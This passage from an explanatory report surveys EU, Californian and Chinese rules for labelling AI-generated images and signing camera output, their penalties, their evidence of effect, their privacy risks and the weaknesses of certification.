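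FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could owe €3 billion. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. Nobody has to label content published before the duties began.

The AI Act does not prescribe a method of marking, so the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, says that AI providers attach digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark under the code, and may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output. Signatories promise to make the marks non-removable "to the best of their abilities", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code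 of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. In return, they can rely on the code to show regulators that they comply with the Act.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Apple, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Signing is optional, since a company can meet the legal duty in another way. Adobe's image generator already signs its output by default. Katz reported in August that Midjourney's generator attached no manifest and that the company had set no date for adding one.

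### California's rules for generators, platforms and cameras

The California legislature passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, with a planned start in January 2026. The legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. Two more bills changed the act on 30 September 2026, about eight weeks after it took effect.

California's SB 1000 rewrote the duties of AI providers. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), every image, video or sound recording that a generator creates or substantially alters must carry a hidden label, where technically feasible. The label gives the provider, the system, the date and time, and a unique identifier, and records whether the system created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Providers must also offer a free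 tool that checks whether their own system made a file, or direct users to someone else's tool.

The original act covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold with immediate effect, so the act now applies to any generator available to the public in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) adds that providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. Cropping, resizing and colour changes no longer count as AI alterations.

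The other bill, AB 2713, rewrote the duties of large platforms. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass-messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a platform must look for provenance records, show whether a record identifies the content as AI-made or camera-captured, and let users inspect the record. It may not knowingly strip a record if keeping it is technically feasible. Once the duties begin, a large platform that removed Content Credentials, as all eight platforms did in The Washington Post's 2025 test, would probably break the law.

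The rule for cameras begins a year later and covers phones, voice recorders and any other device that can record pictures or sound. By default, the device must attach a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the date and time. This applies only to devices "first produced for sale in the state" from 2028, so a manufacturer might argue that an older model still in production is exempt. Unlike the rule for labels on AI output, the camera rule does not require the record to be very hard to remove.

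Apple's Reference Image in its current form would probably not satisfy this rule, because the owner has to switch it on and the format is Apple's own. California requires records to follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, so platforms will have no duty to keep or display Apple's proof unless Apple makes it compatible with such a standard.

California's penalties are small compared with the EU's. A provider that offered no checking tool for a year would owe about $1.8 million (365 × $5,000) if a court counted one violation a day. The amount could be far larger if courts counted every unlabelled image as a separate violation, which is unclear from the text of the law. Only public lawyers, such as the Attorney General, can sue for the penalty, so a person deceived by an unlabelled fake cannot collect it.

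The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the experts who led the work on marking for the EU code, who called the European and Californian rules "aligned". That description fits the rules for AI providers, but the AI Act does not require platforms to preserve provenance records or cameras to create them.

### China's visible and hidden labels

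China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with three other government bodies. Providers must put a visible label on AI content that might mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The standard sets details such as the minimum height of the lettering on an AI-made picture, which is 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side.

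The hidden label records that the content is artificial, along with a name or code for the provider and a number for the item. When someone uploads a file, the platform must look for this label and tell viewers what it finds, using three degrees of certainty:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If the metadata has no label but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
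- If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected to be AI-generated.

Under China's labelling measures, users must declare the AI content they post, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check how those apps label it. The measures set no fines and leave regulators to punish violations under existing laws. Katz notes that China has not extended comparable duties to hardware makers.

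### Why an unmarked image is still unproven

A mark on AI output helps only if the forger uses a tool that adds the mark and then leaves it in place. A camera's signature works without the forger's cooperation, if honest photographers sign their pictures and forgers can't get theirs signed.

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 images online are real and 100 are AI-made. Casual users made 90 of the AI images with generators that obey the law, and forgers made the other ten with tools that add no mark. Even if every mark survives and every platform displays it, 910 images remain unmarked. Ten of these, or 1.1%, are fake, compared with 10% of all images. The law therefore makes an unmarked image more likely to be real, but the fakes it leaves unmarked include all those that someone deliberately disguised.

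The average also does little to help someone judge a suspicious picture. An editor might receive 20 clips from strangers on election night, half of them forged by people who avoided or removed the marks. None of the 20 has a mark, so each is still as likely to be fake as real. The editor would learn more from a camera's signature on the genuine clips.

California's camera rule could provide that evidence, but slowly. If people replace their phones every four years at an even rate, a quarter of phones in use would be covered by the end of 2028 and nearly all by the end of 2031. Suppose 10% of images are fake, no fake carries a signature, and 90% of signatures survive until someone sees the picture. The chance that an unsigned picture is fake would then be 12.5% when a quarter of phones sign and 53% when all of them do. These figures assume that manufacturers use the same settings everywhere.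 Katz thinks AI companies may label content the same way everywhere, because running a separate system for each market is inconvenient and expensive.

### Evidence of effect

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig, provides the best measure of marking before the EU duty. Of the 50 widely used image generators it examined, 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible labelling of deepfakes.

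Ball points out that training new models on unselected AI output can make them worse, so AI companies need to recognise such material and would benefit commercially from a shared standard for marking it. But each company benefits from other companies' marks and gains little from adding its own, which may explain the low rate of marking in 2025.

Repeating the study of 50 generators would be a simple test of Article 50, but it is too early for a fair one. Older generators could leave their output unmarked without breaking the EU rule until their grace period ended on 2 December 2026. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under Article 50 or California's act.

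In an early check, Indicator and WITNESS found that seven of thirteen large AI providers had no dedicated tool for recognising their own output. California had required such tools since 2 August without a grace period, so some of those companies may have been in breach. Since 30 September, however, providers have been able to comply by directing users to another organisation's tool. The bill that made this change also bars earlier lawsuits over conduct that is now legal.

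Some product changes are probably due to the laws, although companies seldom explain their timing. Katz reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all indicated they will adopt C2PA. The growing number of signatories to the EU code also suggests the law has had some effect. But signing only commits them to follow the code, and many are small consultancies and advertising agencies that don't make image generators.

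WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu, four of China's largest social platforms, all introduced labelling features or rules around the day the country's labelling law took effect. It is harder to tell how much AI content now carries a label. The Cyberspace Administration publicises enforcement campaigns, but a count of punished accounts or deleted posts does not show how many unlabelled fakes the agency missed. A more useful test would be to post AI-made images to Chinese platforms and count how many are labelled, as Indicator did on Western platforms. Even then, the Chinese measures would provide no evidence about signed photographs, because they don't require photographs to be signed.

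### False assurance and outdated standards

Ball warned in 2024 that mandates that current technology cannot meet "create the illusion of safety but not the reality of it". Ball prefers laws against malicious distributors, which are easier to enforce because they address harm that has already happened.

California's experience supports part of this warning. In 2026 Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the original act, conceded that the leading provenance techniques were "not accurately described by the law" passed two years earlier. He also acknowledged that visible labels on AI content can imply that everything else is authentic, which is one reason SB 1000 removed the duty to offer them. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where a picture came from. Both points are reasonable, because hidden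 labels avoid misleading people about unlabelled pictures but don't help people recognise an AI-made one until a platform or checking tool reads the label.

The committee's analysis says marks can also mislead when someone feeds a real photograph into an AI generator and gets back an almost identical copy with an AI watermark. This is one of the reversal attacks that worried Young and colleagues, and a law that makes AI watermarks more familiar could make it more effective.

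Legislators have tried to keep their rules from becoming outdated by specifying results rather than technologies. The EU and California both require AI output to be marked only as far as is technically feasible, and SB 1000 calls for legislation to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic". This avoids tying the law to one version of a standard but makes it less clear what a company must do. TechInformed notes that C2PA's metadata can be removed, so a provider that relied on it alone might not meet California's requirement that labels be extraordinarily hard to remove. Adding a watermark would help, though some watermarks can also be removed or faked.

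Laws that refer to "widely adopted specifications" could solve a problem that the market did not. Before these laws, LinkedIn and Instagram each appeared to read only one of two metadata formats, though both formats come from established standards bodies. From January, a large platform that reads only one of them may be breaking California's law, and reading both would cost it little.

### Exposing the person behind the camera

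WITNESS has warned for years that systems for proving where a video came from could expose the people who filmed it. Its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* also asked what would happen to people who could not or would not take part. Katz agrees that provenance records can reveal who filmed something, where and when, and could make it harder for journalists to protect dissidents and whistleblowers. These concerns are more serious when a system is compulsory rather than voluntary, because people may create records without knowing it.

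Under California's law, a camera's required record does not include the owner's name, the location or a serial number. Platforms do not have to display or keep personal information, and an AI provider's checking tool may reveal it only with the express consent of the person concerned. Katz adds that manufacturers may let users turn the recording off.

At a small protest, the time and phone model might still be enough to identify who took a picture. The option to change the default setting protects only people who know about it and use it in time. The law also doesn't require single-use keys like the Pixel 10's.

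The danger is greater in China, where each hidden label contains a provider code and an item number, and platforms add their own codes when they distribute the item. Users generally have to register with their real identity, so a company could link an item to a person if the authorities asked. Users can request AI content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. These rules make both fraud and anonymous satire riskier.

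Labels on AI content can also reveal private information about people. Disability Rights California told legislators that some people who cannot speak use AI voices in everyday conversation. A label on that speech would wrongly suggest that a machine wrote the words and could reveal the speaker's disability. Legislators responded by exempting systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029 and setting a $50,000 penalty for companies that falsely claim the exemption.

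### Free speech and federal pre-emption

American courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes. One would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the other banned people from distributing certain altered material. The AI Transparency Act is easier to defend because no one has to decide whether a video is deceptive or satirical. Courts also give governments more freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts about their products than to restrict what people may say.

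A platform could still object to showing labels it did not choose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated the way platforms select and arrange posts as protected expression, but a court might see a factual note about a file's origin as a minor burden. No ruling appears to have blocked the AI Transparency Act by early December 2026, but the duties platforms were most likely to challenge had not yet taken effect.

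The federal government could also override California's act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, so the act stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Katz reported in August 2026 that the United States had no general federal law on content provenance and that Utah and Washington state had passed laws similar to California's.

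### Generators beyond the law's reach

Anyone can download an open-weight image generator, whose developer has published the trained model, run it on their own computer and delete the code that adds a mark. Article 50 applies to open-source generators too, and California requires providers to act if they know that an identifiable licensee has disabled the labels. The provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the problem or stop using the system. But providers don't have to look for violations, and neither rule can remove copies that people have already downloaded.

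From January, California will also bar websites that distribute these models from knowingly offering a generator that adds no label. This should make unmarked generators harder for casual users to find, but a determined forger can use a foreign website or get a copy from a friend. Hosting sites also face a weaker penalty than other companies, because the act counts each day as a separate violation only for AI providers, large platforms and camera makers.

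Supporters can reasonably reply that a law doesn't have to stop every forger to be useful. Many misleading pictures start as casual jokes or clumsy scams made with popular apps, and marks would help viewers recognise those. Ball also recommends expecting "incremental rather than total progress". The objection that forgers can avoid the marks is much stronger against treating an unmarked picture as real, because the forgers most likely to avoid them have the most to gain.

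### Who checks the records

The EU and California laws are both likely to lead companies to use C2PA, although neither names it. The EU code requires AI providers to sign and time-stamp their metadata securely. IPTC (2026), which works closely with C2PA's standard, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets those criteria. In California, C2PA's standard is the most obvious example of a widely adopted specification for signed records. The laws therefore create customers for a private certification system but do not set up a public one.

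Under Article 50, companies judge their own compliance, and no independent body has to test a generator's marks before launch. National regulators can investigate and fine companies afterwards. The Commission and the AI Board, a group of representatives from the member states, assessed the code of practice as adequate. That assessment covers the measures in the code, not each signatory's products.

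California relies on public lawyers to find violations, and its law apparently allows a platform to display a false provenance record as long as it reproduces the record accurately. The 2025 version required platforms to disclose the availability of provenance data that "reliably indicates" whether an AI system or a camera produced the content. AB 2713 instead requires a user interface that reliably indicates whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or camera-captured.

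The rule for cameras has a similar weakness. Manufacturers must attach the required details to what their devices record, but the rule doesn't require them to protect their keys, undergo outside tests or be on C2PA's trust list. It also doesn't seem to penalise a manufacturer whose camera signs an AI image, as Nikon's did, because it covers only content the device captured. Regulators might still act under general consumer-protection law, as the FTC did against TRUSTe, if the company had promised that its signatures were reliable.

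A legal duty to have a provenance record does not make anyone want an accurate one. The same was true of the credit ratings that insurers needed for their regulators and the audits that Gujarat's factories had to file. California's law penalises missing records more clearly than inaccurate ones, so it could lead more media to carry records without making those records much more accurate.

China's government wrote the technical standard itself and relies on platforms and officials to enforce it. The required label is ordinary metadata, and the standard allows a signature or similar protection but doesn't require one. China therefore relies partly on a ban on forging labels to protect them, whereas C2PA's system uses cryptography. The ban may deter a Chinese company that regulators can punish, but a viewer who receives a file from a stranger can't use the law to check whether its label is genuine.

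Katz says that "private actors police themselves" under C2PA's present arrangement, and suggests that libraries, archives and museums could help decide which signers to trust. Neither the EU nor California has given them that role. California's camera rule could put much more pressure on C2PA's own checks, because the rule's definition of a recording device includes laptops and video doorbells. C2PA's programme already had a queue in May 2026. As 2028 approaches, manufacturers will want quick approval, and those that skip the programme may still meet the legal requirement with signatures that C2PA's checking software does not trust.
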